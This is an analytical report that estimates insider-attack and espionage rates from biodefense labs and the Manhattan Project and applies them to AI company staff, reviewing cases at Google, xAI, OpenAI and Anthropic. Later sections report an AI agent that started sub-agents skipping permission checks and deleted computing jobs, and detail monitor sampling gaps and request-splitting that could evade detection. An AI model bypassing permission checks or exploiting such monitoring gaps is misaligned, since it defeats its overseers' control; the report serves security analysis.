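The National Academies' *The Current Regulatory Environment*, using FBI figures, gives a higher count of about 13,609 in September 2009, almost a third more than GAO's count nine months earlier. People with approvals at more than one laboratory probably explain little of the gap, since in 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had only 9,225 approvals for 8,902 people. In 2009 an approval could last five years, so the FBI may have been counting people who had already left their jobs. If the higher count was right and the workforce then shrank steadily until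 2017, the total rises to about 258,000 person-years. An estimate of 250,000 is close enough to both this total and the lower one.

This figure includes many people with little opportunity to do harm. The National Academies note that some maintenance workers need approval, as do the officials who oversee compliance, even if they never go near a sample. Most state and local laboratories in the program don't work with select agents regularly and are registered in case one turns up in a patient's sample. The rate among scientists who handle dangerous pathogens every week is therefore probably higher than the average.

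### One attack in 250,000 person-years

One attack in 250,000 person-years is a rate of 4 per million workers per year. At that rate, a workforce of 10,000 would have one deadly attacker about every 25 years. If Dana, the laboratory technician, keeps her access for 30 years, her chance of becoming one is about 1 in 8,000, based on the base rate alone.

A single event is very little evidence, and the Poisson distribution shows how little. It describes counts of rare events that happen independently of one another. If a population should produce μ events on average, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is:

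**P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!**

The 95 percent range covers the values of μ that are reasonably consistent with seeing one attack. If μ were as low as 0.025, there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of seeing any attack. If μ were as high as 5.57, there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of seeing one or none. Dividing these two values of μ by 250,000 gives a range of about 0.1 to 22 per million per year.

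The top of that range is about 220 times the bottom. For the workforce of 10,000, that means between one attacker every 1,000 years and one every four or five years. Settling the dispute over the 2009 headcount would change the estimate by about 6 percent, so better personnel records would do little to narrow the range.

### Twenty-five years without another attack

No other deadly attack by an approved worker has come to light. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published in 2026, still describes the anthrax letters as the deadliest bioweapon attack in modern American history. The record from 2002 through 2026 is therefore zero known deadly attacks in about 236,000 person-years.

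The rule of thumb for events that haven't happened, known as the rule of three, follows from the Poisson formula, in which the probability of seeing no events is e^(−μ) and falls to 5 percent when μ is about 3:

**upper limit with no events = 3 ÷ person-years**

For the period since 2001, the upper limit is about 13 per million per year.

The years without an attack since 2001 are only weak evidence that 4 per million is too high. At that rate, the expected number of attacks over the period is 0.94, and there is a 39 percent chance of seeing none. Lowering the upper limit to 4 per million would require 750,000 person-years without an attack, or nearly 60 more years at today's staffing.

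The upper limit on the theft rate is even looser. The Federal Select Agent Program (2016) received no reports of theft in 2015, and later reports show none for 2018, 2019 or 2021 through 2024. Those seven years cover roughly 63,000 person-years, so by the rule of three, the rate could be as high as 48 reported thefts per million person-years.

### Two rates for spies

Four known spies worked at wartime Los Alamos. The laboratory opened in the spring of 1943 and had a few thousand workers by the summer of 1945. Roughly assuming an average of 2,000 people over two and a half years, there were 800 spies per million person-years (four in 5,000). If the true average was half or double that, the rate would be 1,600 or 400.

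The rate for Americans with security clearances is far lower. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), a study for the Defense Department research center PERSEREC, counts 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses between 1947 and 2015. More than four million people held clearances in 2015, but the number was lower in some earlier decades. If it averaged three million over the 69 years, the total would be about 200 million person-years, and the rate would be about one spy per million people per year. Some of the 209 had no clearance, so the rate for cleared people alone is slightly lower.

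These rates differ by a factor of about 800, which is too much to be explained by chance. Los Alamos had an extremely valuable secret, and Soviet intelligence already had couriers and sympathizers in place to help obtain it. Some of the staff were communists, or thought of the Soviet Union as an ally that deserved to know. A typical cleared American might instead manage a supply depot unknown to foreign intelligence services. The Los Alamos count may also be more complete, because American codebreakers could read some Soviet cables and investigators therefore learned an unusual amount about the wartime spies.

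The lower rate makes screening look much harder than it did in the polygraph example, where 10 of 10,000 employees were spies. That example used the share of people who are spies at a given time, while these rates count new spies per year. If spies stay active for five years on average, one new spy per million people per year means about five active spies per million. At the polygraph's sensitive setting, testing a million people would flag four of the five spies along with about 160,000 loyal employees, so about one in 40,000 flagged people would be a spy.

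### A separate rate for releases

Carelessness and accidents need a separate rate from attacks, because a combined rate would hide the attacks. Registered laboratories reported 170 releases in 2023 and 2024, over 17,501 person-years of approved access. That is about 9,700 releases per million person-years, or about one a year for every 100 people with access. This is more than 2,000 times the estimated rate of deadly attackers.

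Including all the releases reported in 2024 would triple the rate, but it would be a mistake because most came from unregistered laboratories, whose staff aren't among the approved people counted in the person-years.

The release rate also includes both reckless acts and honest mistakes, and reporting is incomplete. The Federal Select Agent Program reported that routine blood tests in 2015 showed three laboratory workers had been exposed to a select agent, although nobody knew of any incident that could have caused it. Thefts are probably even less likely to be reported, because exposed workers could get treatment by reporting, while thieves have every reason to stay silent.

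| Event | Known events | Person-years | Rate per million per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly attacker, select agent workers, 2001–2026 | 1 | 250,000 | 4 | 0.1–22 |
| Deadly attacker, same group, 2002–2026 | 0 | 236,000 | – | up to 13 |
| Reported theft of a select agent, seven years | 0 | 63,000 | – | up to 48 |
| Spy, wartime Los Alamos | 4 | 5,000 | 800 | 220–2,050 |
| American spy, 1947–2015 | 209 | 200 million | 1 | 0.9–1.2 |
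| Reported release, registered laboratories, 2023–2024 | 170 | 17,500 | 9,700 | 8,300–11,300 |

The ranges in the table cover only chance. The rate for American spies also depends on the size of the cleared population, which is a guess, and on the number of spies who were never caught, which nobody knows. Either uncertainty could move the rate well outside its narrow range of 0.9 to 1.2.

### Cases nobody discovered

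If investigators discover only a fraction of the events, the true rate is the observed rate divided by that fraction. For example, if they miss half of the events, the true rate is twice the observed rate.

Los Alamos shows how long an undercount of spies can take to correct. In 1950 the public knew of two spies there, Fuchs and Greenglass, which would have given a rate of 400 per million. The rate rose to 600 when Hall's name came out in 1995, and to 800 after historians identified Seborer in 2019. Any rate for recent espionage is probably also too low, because some spies have yet to be identified.

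Deadly attacks are harder to hide, because people get sick and doctors look for the cause. An attacker who used a disease that already circulates might still go unnoticed, because the deaths would look natural. If half of all deadly attacks escaped notice, the biodefense rate would be 8 per million instead of 4. The share seems unlikely to be that large for anthrax or Ebola, since a case of either would start an investigation almost anywhere in the United States.

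Thefts are the most likely to go undiscovered. The FBI looked into all 12 losses reported in 2015 and found only record-keeping errors and samples that staff had destroyed by mistake, but it can't investigate a theft that no laboratory noticed.

### If an insider didn't send the letters

The biodefense rate depends on one case that never went to trial. A simple adjustment is to multiply the count by the probability that an insider was responsible. If that probability is 80 percent, the expected count is 0.8 and the rate is 3.2 per million. Doubt about Ivins himself has a smaller effect, because the count stays at one if a different insider sent the letters.

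If an outsider carried out the attack, though, the count is zero in 250,000 person-years, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 12 per million. The equivalent limit with one attack is 19 per million. (This is lower than the 22 in the table because it puts the whole 5 percent chance of error at the top, while the table splits it between both ends.) Someone planning for a bad case would prepare for much the same danger either way, so the evidence about the flask, though very important for judging Ivins, has limited effect on the estimate of risk from everyone else.

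### Choosing the group after the attack

The choice of reference class can change the rate far more than the attribution does. Ivins worked for the federal government, and according to GAO's figures, federal employees made up about 29 percent of approved workers from 2004 through 2008. If the same share held throughout, one attack works out to about 14 per million federal laboratory workers per year.

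The rate is much higher if we count only people who could have obtained spores from the flask. There were about 419 of them between 1997 and the attacks. If all of them had access for four years, one attacker among them means about 600 per million per year. But nobody would have singled out those 419 people before the attacks. They form a group only because investigators traced the spores to that flask, and choosing the group this way inflates the rate.

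A start date can have the same effect. The count of 250,000 person-years begins in 2001, the year of the only attack. There is a practical reason for this, since no good headcounts exist for earlier years, but it still inflates the rate. If 4,000 people a year had similar access from 1981 through 2000 and none killed anyone, exposure grows to 330,000 person-years and the rate falls to 3 per million. Starting in 2002 leaves no attacks in the record. A common statistical compromise for getting a single estimate in that case is to add half an event to the count, which gives about 2 per million.

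The espionage figures have the same problem, since people study Los Alamos because it had spies. The whole Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them building or running the plants. If it averaged 80,000 over three years, the five spies described earlier work out to about 20 per million people per year, about one-fortieth of the rate for Los Alamos. Counting those who passed information from Berkeley and Chicago would raise the project-wide rate somewhat. That rate is the better starting point when all we know about a person is that they work on an important secret project. The Los Alamos rate is more appropriate if the person also knows the design and a foreign government badly wants it.

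The best protection is to choose the class based on access and motive, before looking at where the events fell. When two classes both seem reasonable, it's more honest to report both rates than to pick one.

### Safeguards that already shaped the record

All of these rates come from workplaces with some security, such as guards, locks, background checks and the presence of colleagues. Without those protections, the rates would presumably be higher. If safeguards stopped three of every four would-be attackers, the same workforce without them would have produced 16 per million instead of 4.

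Nobody knows the real share, but the FBI's check on applicants can account for only part of it. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that by the end of 2015 the FBI had carried out 58,734 checks and identified 345 people whom the law barred from access. If each had worked with select agents for ten years, they would have added 3,450 person-years. At the base rate of 4 attackers per million person-years, we would expect 0.014 attackers among them. The barred applicants would have to be about 70 times as likely to attack as everyone else for the check to have prevented one attack on average.

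That's possible for someone whom intelligence agencies link to terrorism, but less plausible for most of the people the check stopped. The National Academies report that nearly 70 percent of those barred by September 2009 had been convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and that 22 of the 58 people who appealed won. The check may also deter dangerous people from applying, which a count of rejections wouldn't show.

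The only attack happened under older, weaker rules, before Congress required these checks in 2002. There have been no attacks since, but a quarter century without one was fairly likely even at the old rate, so we can't tell from the record whether the new rules made a difference.

### When insiders influence each other

The Poisson formula assumes that one insider's decision has no effect on another's. But Greenglass and Seborer both came to spying through their families. When cases cluster, the range should be wider than the formula gives. If the four Los Alamos spies counted as only two independent events, the top of the range would be 30 times the bottom, instead of about nine.

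People's decisions can also be correlated even if they never meet. Fuchs and Hall decided separately to spy, but the same war, ideology and secret influenced both. Shared causes like these make the rate of spying rise and fall. Suppose spies appear at a rate of 1 per million in nine decades out of ten, and at 100 per million in the tenth, when a rival government wants something badly. The long-run average is about 11 per million. An analyst who studied only the calm decades would report 1 per million, with a narrow range, and would underestimate the rate in the tenth by a factor of 100.

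This weakness is more serious than uncertainty about headcounts or attribution, because more data from calm years doesn't fix it. It is also the main reason to treat the rate for all cleared Americans as a poor guide to any organization whose secrets have suddenly become valuable.

### Published estimates

Few researchers have published estimates of how often people with biological training attempt deliberate attacks. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that about 0.3 in every million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try to make a virus for an attack in a given year. He draws on past cases, comparisons with other kinds of events, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. He also cites earlier attempts to quantify such risks, including an assessment by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific of research that makes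 viruses more dangerous.

Righetti's rate of 0.3 per million is about 13 times lower than 4 per million, but it falls within the range of 0.1 to 22. At that rate, 250,000 person-years would produce at least one attacker about 7 percent of the time. The letters could therefore have been bad luck in a population whose true rate is below 4 per million.

One would also expect the rates to differ because they measure different things. Righetti estimates how many people would try to engineer a virus and start an epidemic, which is harder than using bacteria from one's own laboratory and may appeal to fewer people. His population includes all biologists with the right doctorate, most of whom don't have select agents in their laboratories. On the other hand, he counts attempts, while the rate of 4 per million counts only attacks that killed someone. If other insiders made attempts that failed or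 that colleagues stopped, the rate of insider attempts is higher than 4 per million and the gap between the two estimates is wider.

The number of trained biologists provides a rough check. Transformer reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year. If they had done so since 2001, these graduates would have accumulated about three million person-years by now. None is known to have killed anyone with a pathogen, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one case per million person-years. This is consistent with Righetti's figure and somewhat below the rate for select agent workers. Access may explain the difference, but so may chance, because the two groups differ by only one case.

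Righetti's model also separates the desire to attack from the ability to do it. He puts the current chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15 percent a year, and a panel of six experts and five experienced forecasters gave a median of 0.1 percent. If AI systems could coach people through the laboratory work and help them plan an attack, his estimate rises to about 1 percent a year. The rate at which biologists with doctorates try stays at 0.3 per million, and most of the increase comes from people who previously lacked the skill. The laboratory record is most useful for estimating the desire to attack, because it shows how rarely people who already have the means do harm.

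## Insider incidents at AI companies

The public record of what insiders at AI companies have done with their access is short because powerful models are only a few years old. The best-documented cases are a proven theft, a criminal charge awaiting trial, an employer's lawsuit, and several lapses that one company disclosed itself. None involves an attempt to use a model to kill people. But companies have kept incomplete records of how insiders use their models, so the lack of known attempts is only limited evidence that none has occurred.

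| Who | Company | Conduct | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Google | Stole files on AI chips and data centers | Theft proved, appeal pending; judge threw out the espionage convictions |
| Xuechen Li | xAI | Copied trade secrets before resigning | Alleged in a 2025 lawsuit |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan | OpenAI | Hid a recorder in a conference room | Charged, free on bond |
| About 50,000 contractors | Anthropic | Used models without blocking classifiers | Company disclosed it and found no clear misuse |
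| A few contractors | Anthropic | Used models through a key they had no right to | Company confirmed it |
| One employee | Anthropic | Ran unmonitored agents, one of which deleted many jobs | Company disclosed it |

### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files covered Google's custom AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models. Because they described the technology used to make models, the files were more like plans for an enrichment plant than plans for a bomb.

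While at Google, Ding secretly discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then started another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, eight months after those uploads ended, he downloaded the files to his own computer. He resigned less than two weeks later.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On August 20 a federal judge threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*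 explains that the judge upheld the theft convictions but found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

Each theft count carries up to ten years in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

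Ding has therefore been proven to be a thief but not a spy. The evidence of a link to the Chinese state included his application to a government talent program in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China match the computing power of other countries. Either a spy or a founder seeking public money for a startup might have written that. In both cases, he seems to have been pursuing his own business plans.

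### Xuechen Li

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made similar accusations against Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) summarizes the complaint. Li sold about $7 million of company stock in late July 2025. xAI alleges that on the day of the second sale he copied trade secrets about its Grok model onto his own devices. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI.

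xAI says it discovered the copying on August 11, during a routine review of security logs, and that Li then confessed in person and in a handwritten note. These claims come from one side of a commercial dispute. xAI did not sue OpenAI or allege that Li ever started work there.

If xAI's account is right, the company discovered the copying from its logs 17 days after it happened and two weeks after Li had resigned. That may be soon enough for a trade secrets lawsuit, since a court can order someone to return or destroy files, but it could be far too late if an employee had copied model weights and passed them on.

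### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The most serious pending case is against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the government's account. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and left it there about two days earlier. Cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. Agents arrested him on October 9.

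Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. According to *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, they have not said what he wanted the recordings for. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. They also say a Saudi military official paid for the one-way ticket his wife and son used to leave the country the day after his arrest.

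Combs (2026), in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, reports the defense's first public statement. The suspect's lawyers say he had bought one-way tickets for the family more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, because they planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November.

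On October 19 a judge ordered Alfozan held without bail because of a "significant" risk that he would flee, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On November 24 a judge granted bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. He must pay half of the $1 million bond, and three longtime friends are guaranteeing the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case.

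The charge does not mention a foreign government, so a jury could convict Alfozan of bugging the room, or trying to, without deciding whom he did it for. As in Ding's case, the connection to a foreign state is so far the least supported part of the accusation.

Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) say the case shows why AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. The case only partly supports this. Limits on file access would not have kept a recorder out of a meeting room, though a locked door might have. Prosecutors also say Alfozan used an AI tool meant for employees to look up which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet its ministers. Limiting what the tool could show an engineer would have made that search harder.

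### 50,000 contractors without the filter

The largest known lapse in access was an accident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that the company had left its blocking classifiers off for eleven months for outside contractors. They talk to Anthropic's models and judge the answers, and their feedback is used in training.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on any of Anthropic's contractor chats. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged.

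The outside vendors that supplied these people, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Many of those vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have gotten hired at one of the vendors.

If everyone had access for the whole period, the exposure was about 46,000 person-years. The true figure is probably much lower, because contractors come and go. Still, 50,000 people is more than five times the number of Americans approved to work with select agents, all of whom have at least passed an FBI records check.

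### What the review found

Anthropic still had transcripts of the conversations, so it used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search every message people had sent during the gap for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who use the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous answers out of a model so that the company can fix the weakness. The remaining 62 came from neither source.

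Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

That conclusion is probably right, mainly because so few people want to make a biological weapon. The review adds less support than it appears to. According to The Next Web, staff read 92 of the 1,197 flagged transcripts. By the rule of three, finding no problems in a random sample of 30 is consistent with problems in as many as one in ten transcripts, or about 35 of the 378 from red-teaming.

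An attacker would also be hardest to spot in red-teaming. Red-teamers ask for dangerous information as part of their job, so a malicious red-teamer's transcript could look the same as an honest colleague's. Anthropic names a red-teaming role in its own footnote as the kind that would have suited an attacker. The same problem applies to the 757 transcripts from its own teams. If the reviewers set them aside because staff had good reasons to ask, they assumed that the staff were honest, so their review can't count as evidence of that honesty.

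Another weakness is that a careful person could spread a project over many requests, each innocent by itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic makes this point elsewhere in the same document, when it argues for keeping customers' data longer. Anthropic is reassured partly because the contractors' conversations were short and because it thinks serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated use. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is about 2,700 each, which is a lot of repeated use even if every conversation was brief. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that one conversation could be enough for someone stuck on a single problem.

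Anthropic wrote that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also revised its previous assessment, which had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. It had published that assessment in February, while the filter was still off.

Little outside checking of this part of Anthropic's risk report is public. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review covered only the section on models that might act against their developers' wishes, and it was based solely on what Anthropic had written.

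### The exposed key

A smaller incident on the same platforms involved deliberate misconduct. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at its data-labeling vendors were using models without permission. Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly, and had then used several models for purposes outside their assigned work.

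One of these was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. They could use it for about two weeks, with no classifier blocking biology content. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights or customer data, and thezvi notes that the company reviewed the logs and rated the risk as low.

These contractors were at least reckless, since they knowingly went beyond the access their jobs gave them. Whether any of them was malicious depends on what they wanted the models for. People who want to try a famous model are much more common than people who want to make a weapon, and curiosity would explain everything Anthropic has described. But the company learned of the contractors' access from a tip, and without it they might have kept that access longer.

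Model weights have stronger protection than this. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to them, a version of the two-person rule, and limits how much data can leave its systems. However, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's security standard covers criminals, activists and corporate spies but explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders. A senior engineer with Klaus Fuchs's access and patience would therefore fall outside the standard. Anthropic says no leading AI developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders.

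### The agents that deleted the jobs

The same document describes a case closer to that of the careless laboratory worker. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, an open-ended assignment on a group of computers holding very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of them deleted many computing jobs that were running or waiting to run.

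The company had not logged or monitored this employee's use of AI, and it learned about the agents only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this without a record.

The employee would fit the definition of reckless if they knew that the agents would skip the checks and went ahead anyway. But they may have relied on instructions that nobody had updated. That would be an honest error, and most of the fault would lie with the company, as it did with the CDC's anthrax samples in 2014. Anthropic says it has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all work on its most sensitive computers.

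If these agents had copied something instead of deleting it, no jobs would have disappeared, and it's not clear that anyone would have noticed.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

The recorder did not surprise some former OpenAI employees. In *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a November Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, five people familiar with the matter said staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They took the concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

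Their main complaint was that information was too widely available. OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, so anyone who could open it could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The code was dense and complicated, which may once have discouraged snooping, but this no longer protects it because AI agents can search through that much material.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and governments, and that its recent actions show the program is working. It said much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate collections with strict access controls, and that its main collection does not contain model weights.

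Anonymous former employees may have grudges or not know what has changed since they left, but Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, made much the same complaint under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". One of the sources also said that in August OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on improving its security infrastructure. This suggests that OpenAI thought its security was inadequate, but also that managers were acting before anyone found the recorder. Staff found the recorder after about two days, which also supports OpenAI's side.

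Groves also put speed first, but the Manhattan Project had compartmentalization and a large security force to limit the damage.

### How much the silence proves

The public would usually learn that an employee had tried to misuse a model only if the company recorded the attempt, looked at the record, and disclosed what it found, and each of these steps can fail.

The deleted jobs show a failure to record. Even where records exist, automated monitors read only some of them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitors check all responses of one common type from its most widely used agent software, but only 0.2 percent of some other internal traffic. Suppose an employee sends 100 harmful requests through a channel sampled at that rate:

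**chance that a monitor reads at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 ≈ 18%**

With 1,000 requests the chance rises to 86 percent. Sampling is therefore much better at catching something a model does thousands of times than at catching one person's short project. The monitors also look mainly for misbehavior by the model, such as deception or sabotage. If an employee asked a dangerous question and the model answered as asked, the exchange might not trigger them.

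Records don't reveal an incident until someone reads them. The Office of Rep. Casar noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest break-in by the company's models during security tests had gone undetected for roughly three months, until the company reviewed its transcripts.

Companies can often choose whether to disclose insider incidents, and they have been slow to discuss them. *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that when Anthropic gave this warning in September 2026, it said no company had yet publicly shared evidence of such misuse. So even for customers, who vastly outnumber staff, the lack of public evidence was partly due to companies' reluctance to publish. Companies do describe some abuse, as in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which presents cases from December 2025 through August 2026. But a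 case involving a company's own employee would be more embarrassing, and the company might prefer to fire the person quietly.

Bayes' theorem shows how much silence should count. If *p* is the chance that an attempt happened, judged before considering the silence, and *d* is the chance that the public would have heard about it, then:

**chance that it happened, given silence = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)**

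Suppose *p* is 10 percent. If the public would have heard about 90 percent of attempts, silence lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If the public would have heard about 20 percent, silence lowers it only to about 8 percent. Nobody knows the value of *d*, but the incidents above suggest that it is closer to 20 percent for a quiet attempt that failed.

A successful attack would be much harder to hide than a request to a model for help, even if the company kept poor logs. The absence of reported cases is therefore strong evidence that no AI company insider has used a model to cause mass casualties, but weak evidence that no insider has asked a model how to do it.

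Better logs would make the absence of reported incidents more informative. Anthropic has said it plans to keep records of all critical AI development activity and use AI to check them for, among other things, "concerning behavior by insiders". It intends to finish this before AI research automation reaches a threshold set in its safety policy, and thezvi thinks the company is not close.

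## Whether the laboratory rates apply to AI staff

AI companies are too young to have base rates of their own, so an estimate for their staff has to start from the laboratories. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

**expected harmful acts per year = people with access × yearly rate of serious attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds**

Suppose 5,000 people can use a dangerous model, one in 100,000 of them makes a serious attempt each year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The company should then expect 0.005 harmful acts a year, or one every 200 years.

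The biodefense rate of 4 per million counts only attackers who killed someone, so it already combines the second and third numbers and can't serve as the second alone. Multiplying it by a chance of success would discount for failure twice. Righetti's figure of 0.3 per million for biologists counts attempts, so it does have to be multiplied by the chance of success.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives separate estimates for each step in a well-funded group's attempt to build a new kind of biological weapon. According to thezvi, the company puts the chance that a given group tries at 1 to 10 percent, that it succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and that the weapon is then used, on purpose or by accident, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. The overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the result of multiplying the three probabilities if there are about ten such groups.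 thezvi thinks the figures for trying and for use are too low.

### 5,000 staff or 50,000 people

At 4 per million, a company that gives 5,000 staff access should expect 0.02 deadly attackers a year, or one every 50 years. If contractors bring the total to 50,000, the figure is 0.2 a year, or one every five years.

| Borrowed rate | Per million per year | Expected per year, 5,000 people | Expected per year, 50,000 people |
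|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly attacker, low end | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| Deadly attacker, main estimate | 4 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Deadly attacker, high end | 22 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| American spy, 1947–2015 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Spy, whole Manhattan Project | 20 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spy, wartime Los Alamos | 800 | 4 | 40 |

Under the main estimate, the smaller group has an 18 percent chance of including at least one deadly attacker over ten years, and the larger group has an 86 percent chance. At the low end of the range, the chances are 0.5 percent and 5 percent.

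The spy rates count people who passed on secrets, so they are relevant to the theft of model weights and research code, not to deaths. They also shouldn't be applied to everyone with access. For 50,000 people, the Los Alamos rate gives forty spies a year, which is absurd if most of those people only rate a model's answers and know nothing a foreign government would want. If 200 employees can reach the weights or know the most important methods, the same rate gives 0.16 spies a year among them, or about one every six years.

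The contractors who used Anthropic's models without biological filters provide a small test of the biodefense rate. They had at most about 46,000 person-years of access. At 4 deadly attackers per million person-years, the expected number among them is at most about 0.18, so the chance of seeing none was at least about 83 percent. By the rule of three, the absence of an attack rules out only rates above about 65 per million person-years, and that threshold is higher if many contractors stayed for just a few weeks.

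### How AI companies differ from laboratories

The rate for AI staff is the laboratory rate multiplied by how likely they are to try, relative to laboratory staff, and by how likely their attempts are to succeed, relative to laboratory staff's attempts. If AI staff were twice as likely to try and their attempts were a tenth as likely to succeed, a rate of 4 per million would become 0.8 per million. This doesn't discount for failure twice, because the second multiplier is the ratio of the two groups' chances of success.

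Copying a file leaves nothing missing, so it is much easier to hide than stealing uranium, which a plant can weigh, but only slightly easier to hide than stealing a trace of bacteria. Model weights are very large files, so Anthropic's limits on outgoing data help to protect them. The limits do little to protect research code, which is much smaller, and nothing to protect a method that an employee remembers.

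A model may also supply skills the person lacks, which raises the chance of a successful attack. Most people who handle select agents already have laboratory training, and most AI staff presumably don't. *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* (Ben_N, 2026) cites a virology test on which an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52 percent, at the top of the range for the human experts tested. It also cites a laboratory trial in which AI seemed to help with particular tasks but had no significant effect on whether people completed all three core tasks. Results like this go out of date quickly. The Next Web reports that by August 2026 Anthropic was saying its models might significantly help relevant attackers, though they could not yet replace scarce experts.

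The need for physical steps, by contrast, lowers the rate of deadly attacks. Whoever sent the anthrax letters probably had a flask of spores and a containment laboratory nearby. A software engineer has neither, and would have to find materials, equipment and a place to work without anyone noticing. Ben_N argues for controlling these physical bottlenecks first, because such controls work no matter how capable the models become or how often their filters fail. The need for physical steps has no effect on the rate of theft, which an employee can complete at a keyboard.

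Logging should lower both rates, because an AI company can keep every question an employee asks, whereas a laboratory's door records show only who was in the room. But according to thezvi, Anthropic's monitors mostly skip steps in which a model uses no tools, and researchers read about 50 flagged sessions a week. Someone seeking advice about a weapon might need only written answers, which the monitors would mostly skip. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later expansion of monitoring, but that covers work by AI agents.

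Vetting is lighter at AI companies than at the laboratories, and this probably raises the rate of spying more than the rate of killing. The FBI's check on select agent workers bars so few people that it can't have prevented many attacks. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving AI developers more access to the government's personnel vetting programs. That might help, although Martin and Mercer warn that many established practices in personnel security have little evidence behind them.

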